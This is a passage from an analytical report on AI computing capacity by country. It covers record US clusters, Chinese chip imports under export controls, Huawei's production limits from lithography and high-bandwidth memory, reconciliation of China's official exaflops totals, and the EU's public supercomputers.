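| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24,576 | 24,600 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 585,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | $47 billion |

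The power figure for Colossus 2 excludes cooling, unlike the other power figures. On Epoch AI's usual assumption, the whole site would need about 1,740 MW. The cost given for Colossus 2 covers the whole site, while the other costs cover only hardware. The H100e figures are comparable because Nvidia's B200 and B300 are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision.

Each of Summit's 27,648 chips had a 16-bit speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s, for a total of 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A footnote by Pilz and colleagues gives ten times that total, which is a misprint.

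Until 2024 the record grew mainly because chips got faster. Meta's cluster had fewer chips than Summit but was seven times as fast. Colossus then used about eight times as many chips as Meta's cluster, of the same speed. Colossus's owner installed the first 100,000 chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Colossus 2 has about three times as many chips as Colossus, and each is 2.5 times as fast.

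Meta's place in the table is doubtful. Epoch AI has since estimated that Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100e by August 2024, more than three times as many as Meta's cluster. Pilz and colleagues found few of Google's TPUs, so they could easily have missed a Google cluster that was already larger than Meta's in June.

### Growth in chips, cost and power

Pilz and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips per cluster and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5). They estimated these rates from 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they began operating.

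The record itself grew more slowly, by about 1.9-fold a year over the six years from January 2019. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, with 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast. Summit was far ahead of most other systems in 2019, so the rest of the top ten had more room to grow.

The owners of leading clusters mostly bought the newest chips, so the chips in these clusters also improved faster than AI chips in general, whose 16-bit speed rose about 1.4-fold a year. Nvidia's V100 provided more than 90% of the computing power on the list between 2019 and 2021. The A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 accounted for more than half of the total by July 2024.

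Each year, hardware costs grew 1.9-fold and power needs doubled. Both grew faster than the number of chips, so a typical chip and its supporting equipment cost about 1.2 times as much as the year before and used about 1.25 times as much power. Speed per chip grew faster than either, so computing power per watt rose 1.34-fold a year.

Growth has been faster since Colossus. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year. These rates imply that computing power per megawatt at record sites grows about 1.4-fold a year.

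### The leading sites of late 2026

Three other sites held the record between Colossus and Colossus 2. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana took it in June 2025 with 300,000 H100e, and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta overtook it that October. New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus then alternated until SpaceX expanded Colossus 2 in mid-2026. Epoch AI gives this ranking after its late November revisions:

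| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100e (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

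These five sites together have almost 4.9 million H100e. That is about a quarter of the US total for mid-2026 implied by the customs data, and a smaller share of today's fleet, which has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the 13 large American sites it tracked in late 2025 at only 2.5 million H100e.

New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing power, because Amazon's own chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt than Nvidia's newest.

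SpaceX built Colossus 2 in stages, which Epoch AI dates using satellite images and the company's stock-market filing. Crews began clearing land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by October. Another 110,000 had followed by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more by June.

The exact order of the sites is uncertain. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Three weeks later, Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 by about a third, which it listed as a revision rather than new construction. A change of that size is within the usual margin of error for such estimates.

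All the owners except Meta provide computing power to OpenAI or Anthropic, and SpaceX now does so even though it develops its own models. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of the original Colossus, which has grown to 276,000 H100e.

### From government laboratories to companies

Summit and Frontier belong to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where scientists use them for many kinds of research. Every record holder since Frontier has belonged to a company. Across all countries in Pilz and colleagues' list, companies owned less than 40% of the 16-bit computing power in 2019 and about 80% in March 2025. The public sector's share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. The true shift may have been larger, because the list over-represents public systems.

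The leading public systems became 1.9 times as fast each year, while the leading private ones became 2.7 times as fast, a difference that compounds to about eightfold over six years. The largest public system in March 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which had 22% of the speed of Colossus. It cost about $600 million, less than a tenth as much as Colossus, though governments often get larger discounts on hardware.

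Pilz and colleagues attribute the shift to the money companies could make from AI. Products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot attracted investment in the early 2020s. Companies used the money to build larger clusters and train better models, which brought in more users and investment. A government usually builds a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens because it also has to serve its users.

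The shift also changed the basis of the American lead. In 2019 the United States already hosted most of the known computing power, but much of it was in government laboratories. Countries whose strength was in public supercomputers, such as Japan and Germany, could fall behind even if they kept building them.

### Why the capacity gathered in the United States

American companies already dominated cloud computing and AI development, the two businesses that need AI chips most. In 2019 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 68% of the world cloud market. According to Pilz and colleagues, American companies developed or co-developed 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's database and trained 18 of the 25 largest. These companies had customers for new data centres, and several had their own models to train.

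American companies also had more money to spend. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Access to chips helped too, since Nvidia is American and Google and Amazon design their own.

Capital and access to chips have not been enough to give Japan a large share of the world's AI computing power. It had only 1.4% of the known total in 2025, although it is a rich country, had a world-leading supercomputer in Fugaku, and could buy Nvidia's best chips under American export controls. Japan had no cloud business the size of Amazon's or Microsoft's and no AI developer comparable to OpenAI. Some Japanese capital has gone to the United States instead, where Epoch AI lists the investment company SoftBank as the owner of two planned OpenAI sites.

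CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* mentions Japan's shortage of space and energy, which could also have held it back. This would explain recent years better than 2019, when a leading cluster needed only 13 MW, which a large industrial country could easily supply.

Germany also had money, public supercomputers and access to Nvidia's chips. Its electricity is expensive, partly because demand has fallen. The World Economic Forum's *The AI race is becoming a race to power* (2026) reports that consumption in Germany and Britain has dropped by 15 to 30% since 2005, so the grid's fixed costs are spread over fewer units of electricity. The German grid is also congested. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical AI data centre there takes 42 months from project approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States.

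Their financial model gives an idea of how much this matters. It covers a 100 MW site worth about $10 billion over its lifetime:

| Change to an American site | Effect on lifetime value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | –$877 million |
| One-year delay | –$543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | –$441 million |
| State tax incentives end | –$338 million |
| Revenue rises by 5% | about +$850 million |

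A delay as long as Germany's would reduce the site's value by about 9%. That loss could easily lead a company to build elsewhere, but 5% more revenue would almost make up for it. The model depends on many debatable assumptions about prices and demand, but it suggests that customers matter at least as much as a fast power connection. Germany had no company with a customer base like Amazon's or Google's.

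Having an AI developer doesn't guarantee local computing power either. Britain had DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, but Google bought it in 2014, and Epoch AI associates Google DeepMind with sites in Nebraska, Iowa and Ohio. China was in the opposite position to Japan and Germany. It had large cloud companies, AI developers and plenty of capital, but export controls cut it off from the best chips.

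The United Arab Emirates had the capital and can connect sites even faster than the United States, in about 22 months, but the American government controls its access to chips. The Emirates' first very large site opened only in December 2026, for an American user.

Of these countries, only the United States had the companies, the money and the chips together. Its most distinctive advantage over its allies was probably its companies' own demand for computing power, and over China, its access to chips. There are too few countries to measure how much each cause contributed, especially since success in one area helped pay for the others.

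### Power, permits and local opposition

Electricity is now the main obstacle to adding AI computing power in the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, new power sources took an average of five years to connect to the American grid in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers, which the grid needs to change voltage, take more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes as long as five. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the wait was about one year.

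Many developers avoid the queue by generating power on site. SpaceX installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the border in Mississippi. Epoch AI thinks it may have done this to get faster approval. But turbines are also scarce. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* cites reports that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, has sold its production beyond 2030.

Local opposition to data centres is also growing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes complaints about electricity prices, water, land and the small number of permanent jobs. Some counties have suspended new construction, and legislators from both parties are advancing bills to suspend it statewide. Some governors have turned to new taxes on data centres' energy use.

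These obstacles have not yet slowed the largest projects. OpenAI's Abilene site had its first 147 MW running after 13 months, and the record for power at a single site was still doubling every ten months in September 2026. Developers can also choose between states. Epoch AI's database lists 15 sites in Texas, where approvals are relatively quick, and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

The 24-month estimate for a typical American project assumes a favourable state such as Texas and leaves out early planning and permits. If the typical project took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

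### American capacity abroad

American companies also build in other countries, partly to avoid these constraints and partly to be near their users. Data centres that handle users' requests work better near those users, but ones that train models can be almost anywhere. According to Brookings, Gulf governments also offer cheap energy, easier permits and investment from their sovereign wealth funds.

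*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by investment. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the total investment, although the researchers think they missed much of China's capacity.

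The American share could be considerably higher, because the researchers couldn't identify an operator for a quarter of the AI investment. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024. They count a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides cloud services there, even if it doesn't own the chips.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how much computing power American companies own abroad. According to the customs data, 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside both the United States and China. If American companies owned 56% of that, they would have had about 2.7 million H100e abroad in mid-2026, or 10% of the world total. Adding the 72% located in the United States gives an American-owned share of about 82%, assuming that foreign companies own little of the capacity there.

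A site can be in a different country from the companies that own or use its chips. Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, had 84,000 H100e in May 2026, which count as American by owner and Indonesian by location. Stargate UAE began operating in December 2026 with 253,000 H100e and 200 MW of IT power. The Emirati company G42 owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so this capacity is American only by use. G42 is also one of the users of the Lake Mariner site in New York State, so some capacity in the United States serves an Emirati company.

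Sites abroad carry risks that a count of chips doesn't reflect. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, an Emirati site is normally worth 3.5% more than an American one, but a long war would make it worth 7.8% less. Epoch AI nevertheless projected in June 2026 that Stargate UAE would grow to 2 million H100e by the start of 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now.

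## China: imports, domestic chips and official figures

China built its AI chip fleet mainly from imported Nvidia chips until 2023, and has since relied more on domestic chips, mostly Huawei's. American export controls have repeatedly changed which chips Chinese companies could buy, so importing many chips in a year did not always add much computing power.

### Imports under successive controls

Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in that period at 90%. Nobody has published a reliable count of these early imports, but IDC's totals for all AI computing power in China give a rough ceiling. At 16-bit precision, the totals were 75 exaflops (EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations a second) at the end of 2020 and 260 at the end of 2022.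 These equal about 76,000 and 263,000 H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed.

The controls of October 2022 covered chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast links to other chips. To comply, Nvidia slowed only the links in the A800 and H800. An H800 therefore counts as a full H100e, although it is less useful for large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange results. A year later the US government limited arithmetic speed regardless of link speed, so Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic.

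In 2024 China bought about a million H20s, which added only about 160,000 H100e. Huawei's Ascend 910Bs added about as much, and so did smuggled chips. But H100e understates the H20's value for generating answers, which comes from its fast memory. An H20 can move 4 terabytes a second in and out of memory, compared with 1.6 for a 910B, so the H20s brought about six times as much memory bandwidth as that year's 910Bs.

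When the US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. At the H20's average price of about $12,200, $5.5 billion would have bought 450,000 chips, or 68,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

### The licensed H200s

The H200 is much faster, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100. President Trump said in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing export applications one by one. The government approved sales to 10 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan and were subject to a 25% tariff there.

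The Chinese government then became the main obstacle, because it wants companies to depend less on American technology. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. By early November about 600,000 were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

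Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by then. Even if all 10 approved buyers had received that many, the total would be only 100,000 H100e. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume.

Kress also said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue for the quarter, $107.6 billion. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices for this generation of chips, $2.4 billion would buy 75,000 to 96,000 H200s, far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong. If the sales and stockpile figures are both right, Nvidia must have recorded most of the stockpile as sales in earlier quarters or not yet recorded it.

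A researcher who combines Hong Kong with the mainland, as trade analysts often must, would credit China with up to 600,000 H100e from the stockpile that no Chinese developer can use. That is more than a fifth of the 2.7 million H100e estimated from customs data for China in mid-2026. If the Chinese government let the chips in, they would add about two-thirds as much computing power as all of Huawei's 2026 production.

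### Huawei and the other Chinese designers

Chinese AI chips have been on sale since at least 2019, when Huawei released the Ascend 910A, but developers were slow to train on them. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% had used Western hardware. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

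The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), or CAICT, a state research institute, cites IDC figures showing that Chinese buyers bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in 2024. Over 820,000 of them were domestic, and the domestic share doubled in a year, from 15% to 30%. These figures are a poor measure of computing power because they count chips of all sizes equally.

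Most of the sources with usable estimates fit in one table. All figures are for supply to China at 8-bit precision, or the nearest equivalent for chips that lack it:

| Source | Period | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to January 2025 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 2024 | 425,000 | 0.38 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | To the end of 2025 | 600,000 | 0.76 | 460,000 |
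| All Huawei AI chips | 2026 (projected) | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Licensed Nvidia H200 | 2026, to November | Up to 100,000 | 1 | Up to 100,000 |

The first three rows add up to 780,000 H100e, about two-thirds of what Chinese companies had bought legally or from domestic chipmakers by the end of 2025. The rest would include the A800s and H800s, the last unrestricted imports and the H20s sold in early 2025. The Huawei rows are uncertain. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited 200,000 for Huawei's 910B production in 2024, less than half of what most analysts now estimate.

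In its analysis of Huawei, Epoch AI assumes that the company makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. If that share holds in 2026, the other designers, including Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and Biren, will together add about 220,000 H100e. Baidu already runs a cluster of more than 10,000 of its own chips. These companies have depended heavily on foreign factories. The BR100, for example, was allegedly the fastest AI chip in the world when Biren announced it in 2022. Export controls then stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making it, and Biren never produced it in large numbers.

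### Lithography and yield

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which can print finer lines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error.

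Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030, because it does not think China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

Yield is the share of finished chips that work. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC on comparable processes. Larger pieces of silicon have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips working. The rule behind the example is:

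yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

The same rule helps explain the design of the Ascend 950. Huawei built the 910C from two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 from two of about 400. Under the rule, about 18% of the larger pieces and 35% of the smaller ones would work. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller pieces, so it would produce about 3.3 times as many working ones. Each 950 has two-thirds of the 910C's rated speed, but a wafer of 950s would provide about 2.2 times as much computing power. SMIC's actual defect rates are not public, so these estimates only illustrate the trade-off.

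Huawei avoided SMIC's limits for a while by using silicon from Taiwan. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million pieces of Ascend silicon to Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. Each 910C needs two, so this would be enough for a million 910Cs before packaging losses, more than Huawei had sold by March 2026. Many of the chips counted as China's domestic supply for 2025 therefore contain Taiwanese silicon, along with Korean memory.

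### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is now a tighter limit than silicon. The world's leading suppliers of HBM are two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, and the American company Micron. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the months before, and Epoch AI estimates how long Huawei's part of this stockpile would last:

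1. Huawei received about 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which took 6.1 million stacks.
3. About a fifth of chips fail in packaging, so Huawei actually used about 7.6 million and had 2.8 million left at the start of 2026.
4. At eight stacks per chip and the same failure rate, these would make 280,000 more 910Cs.

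Memory smuggled in 2025 raises the number of 910C chips Huawei can make in 2026 to about 430,000. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

The main Chinese supplier, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity. It used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. To save HBM, Huawei equipped the 950PR, a version of its Ascend 950 chip, with slower memory that CXMT already makes in large amounts. The 950PR suits the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text, because that stage depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth.

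Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 production, by type of memory, is:

| Chip | Memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

### Huawei's output to 2030

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce 880,000 H100e in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% across Epoch AI's ranges. These figures cover one year's production and can't be used to compare China's fleet with America's, because Nvidia also sells to other countries and American companies also use Google's and Amazon's chips.

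Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable HBM as CXMT and its smaller rival XMC could supply to Huawei. Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic speed from each gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

The gap would narrow to about 100-fold in 2028. CXMT's expansion should cut Nvidia's memory advantage to 11-fold, but Nvidia's newer chips would by then deliver nine times as much speed per gigabyte.

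| Year | Memory available to Huawei | Huawei's output, H100e | Compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2026 | Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030 | Chinese HBM only, optimistic expansion | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

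The smuggling row is an extreme case that Epoch AI considers implausible, because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 row assumes that China's memory makers increase the number of wafers they use for HBM 18-fold in four years.

The rows for Chinese HBM understate what Huawei could make without foreign memory, because they leave out the 950PR. Adding the 750,000 950PR chips to the 240,000 with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei could make more chips of this kind if HBM stays scarce, although its published plans through 2029 do not include any.

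Huawei also aims to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon in each package. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, while Nvidia will reportedly stack its own, denser logic in 2028.

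### Judging whole systems

Some people think Huawei's main strength is connecting large numbers of chips, which comparisons of single chips don't measure. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs into one fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, cites the Huawei system as an example of a key technology for large clusters and says it raises the bandwidth between servers 15-fold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "very, very close" behind, though he was lobbying at the time for permission to sell chips there.

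The specifications collected by Blablová and Rahman, with Epoch AI's price of about $40,000 for a B300, allow a rough comparison of the two systems. The power and cost figures cover only the AI chips:

| | CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | Nvidia rack (B300) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| H100e (8-bit) | 292 | 180 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 21 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Power | 269 kW | 86 kW |
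| Cost | $10 million | $2.9 million |
| Power per H100e | 0.92 kW | 0.48 kW |
| Cost per H100e | $34,000 | $16,000 |

Huawei's system is faster and has more than twice the memory, so the argument has some merit. But for the same rated speed, it uses about twice as much power and costs about twice as much. The true difference is probably larger, because these figures leave out Huawei's extra networking equipment.

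The higher price of Huawei's chips matters more than their higher power use. Each H100e in Huawei's system needs an extra 0.44 kilowatts, or about 3,900 kilowatt-hours over a year of constant use. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $390 a year before cooling, compared with an extra $18,000 for the chips. Huawei does better on memory, as the 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 if it costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes.

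Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 chips. It cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so performance will depend on keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips. The design may work well for models whose many small "experts" can be spread over many chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how the network performs under load.

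Better systems can't close the gap in total output, because they only help existing chips do more of the work they are rated for. CAICT reports that Chinese clusters usually have low utilisation in training and that 40 to 50% is a good result. Even if Huawei's chips reached 100% while Nvidia's stayed at 40%, Nvidia's 2026 production would still do about 10 times as much work as Huawei's, compared with 26 times at equal utilisation.

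### Official totals in exaflops

The Chinese government publishes totals for "intelligent computing", its term for AI computing power. The total was 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) gives 2,592 exaflops for the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier.

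These totals count computing power by location, but they are usually published without their numerical precision. At a conference in August 2025, a vice-minister announced 788 exaflops for the end of June that year. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports the figure without a number of bits, but CAICT labels it as 16-bit. TechNode's June 2026 total was 177% higher than a year earlier, which gives 789 exaflops for June 2025. That nearly matches CAICT's figure, so the newer totals are probably 16-bit too.

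The June 2026 total converts to H100e as follows:

| Assumed precision | Speed of one H100 | China's total | US hosted compute ÷ China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 2.2 million H100e | 9 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion operations/s | 1.1 million H100e | 18 |

The last column uses the 20 million H100e that customs data imply for the United States in mid-2026. The 16-bit reading is much closer to the customs figure of 2.7 million H100e for China and fits recent supply better. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the official total grew by about 1,000 exaflops, or 1 million H100e at 16-bit precision. At a steady production rate, Chinese designers would have made about 800,000 H100e in those nine months. The totals cannot be 32-bit, because an H100 does only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second. At that rate, 2,185 exaflops would equal 33 million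 H100e, more than the world total in the customs data.

Older Chinese statistics used 32-bit precision and often combined AI chips with ordinary processors. A glossary from the Beijing Municipal Government defines a data centre's computing power as the sum of the two, measured at 32 bits. CAICT used a similar approach for its world totals. Its 2021 white paper gives 429 exaflops for 2020, of which only 107 came from AI servers, so treating the total as AI computing power would overstate it fourfold. For 2022, CAICT's 2023 white paper gives 906 exaflops, about half of it from AI servers. CAICT estimated these figures from six years of server shipments rather than counting working machines.

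The change of unit makes long-term comparisons unreliable. The government's earlier target for 2025 was just over 300 exaflops of total computing power, 35% of it for AI, or about 105 exaflops. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology now puts AI computing power alone at 1,590 exaflops in 2025, about 15 times as much. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit figures could explain most of the difference, because an H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32 bits.

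Official and commercial figures for the same year also disagree. Gu reported in February 2025 that IDC forecast 1,037 exaflops for that year, and the ministry's figure is 53% higher. Part of the gap may come from better official counting. The official total doubled in the second half of 2025, adding about 810,000 H100e at 16-bit precision, more than Huawei produced in the whole year. The ministry has since said it can monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

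The target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030 comes from the ministry's five-year plan for the information and communications industry (2026). The notes to the plan's table of indicators do not mention precision, so the target could equal 9.9 million H100e if measured at 16 bits, or 5 million if measured at 8 bits. Both figures are below the about 15 million H100e that the United States hosted at the end of 2025.

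The target seems modest compared with China's recent growth. Reaching it from the 2025 level requires growth of 44% a year, less than a third of the rate Xinhua reports for the year to September 2026. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei alone would make more than 9.9 million H100e in 2030. The ministry may have set a target it was sure to meet, or it may expect chips to remain scarce.

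### New sites and spare electricity

The ministry's plan calls for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and some of more than 100,000. China had 52 sites with over 10,000 chips at the end of both June and September 2026, although total capacity grew by 19% in between. Either the new chips went into existing or smaller sites, or officials had not updated the count. The largest Chinese sites that Epoch AI has measured from satellite images, including Huawei's Horinger campus, have only about 100,000 H100e each.

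DeepSeek has reportedly ordered 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. They would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger and about a twentieth of Colossus 2. Their memory bandwidth would equal that of about 190,000 H100s, so the H100e figure understates how well suited they would be to serving users. The order is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and other customers want them too, so delivery could easily take until well into 2027.

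China Daily reports that the state-owned telephone company China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale AI data-centre parks. With the cooling overhead and power use per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger, a one-gigawatt park would hold about 480,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 360,000 H100e. Filling it would take about 40% of Huawei's 2026 output.

Chinese companies are also trying to combine smaller sites. CAICT describes a test in which China Unicom trained a model on computers up to 300 kilometres apart and got more than 95% of the performance of a single cluster. China Mobile reported 98% in a similar test with a 70-billion-weight model. These results are encouraging for China, which has many mid-sized sites, but frontier models are much larger, and synchronising tens of thousands of chips over such distances would be harder.

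Many existing sites are not fully used. CAICT says demand varies widely and singles out centres that local governments and state-owned investment companies built, in some cases before anyone had identified customers. Official totals include this idle capacity.

Electricity is a smaller problem in China than in the United States. The ministry encourages developers to connect data centres directly to wind and solar plants. China's data centres, including those that do no AI work, already have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity. If a gigawatt supports 360,000 H100e, as in the China Mobile example, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2.4 gigawatts with cooling, roughly a tenth of that capacity. China could power several times as many chips as Huawei can supply, so its advantage in electricity will matter much more if chip production or imports increase.

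## The European Union: public supercomputers, planned gigafactories and foreign-owned sites

The 27 EU countries hosted about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, according to an estimate based on customs data. That is roughly 5% of the world total and half of China's. A group of public supercomputers is the best-documented part of the EU total but makes up only about 3% of it. Companies own nearly all the rest, and most of those companies are probably American. The EU plans up to seven sites much larger than the public supercomputers, called AI gigafactories, but bidding to build them was still open in early December 2026.

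### The EU and Europe in the data

Many published figures are for "Europe", which usually includes Britain and Norway. Neither is in the EU, so these figures overstate the EU's share. Euronews (2026) counts 2,269 data centres in the EU, 42% of the American number. Adding Britain raises the total by a fifth, to about 51% of the American number.

Counting Norway also makes a large difference for AI chips. In Epoch AI's list of known clusters from about May 2025, the EU had 4.8% of the computing power and Norway had 1.8%, or 6.6% together. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios about AI and Europe, cites a European share of 6 to 7% for early 2025. The apparent decline from that figure to the EU's 5.1% in 2026 could come entirely from leaving out Norway.

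The number of data centres is also a poor guide to AI computing power. The EU has 42% as many data centres as the United States but only about 7% as much AI computing power, because most data centres contain few AI chips or none.

Norway, which is not in the EU, is contributing €20.4 million to LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer planned in Finland, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). A count by location will include all of its chips in the EU's total, although Norwegian researchers will use some of them.

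### The EuroHPC supercomputers

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. The chip counts below come mainly from EuroHPC JU and the encyclopedia article *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*:

| Machine | Country | Opened | AI chips | H100e (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | 2025 | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 23,500 |
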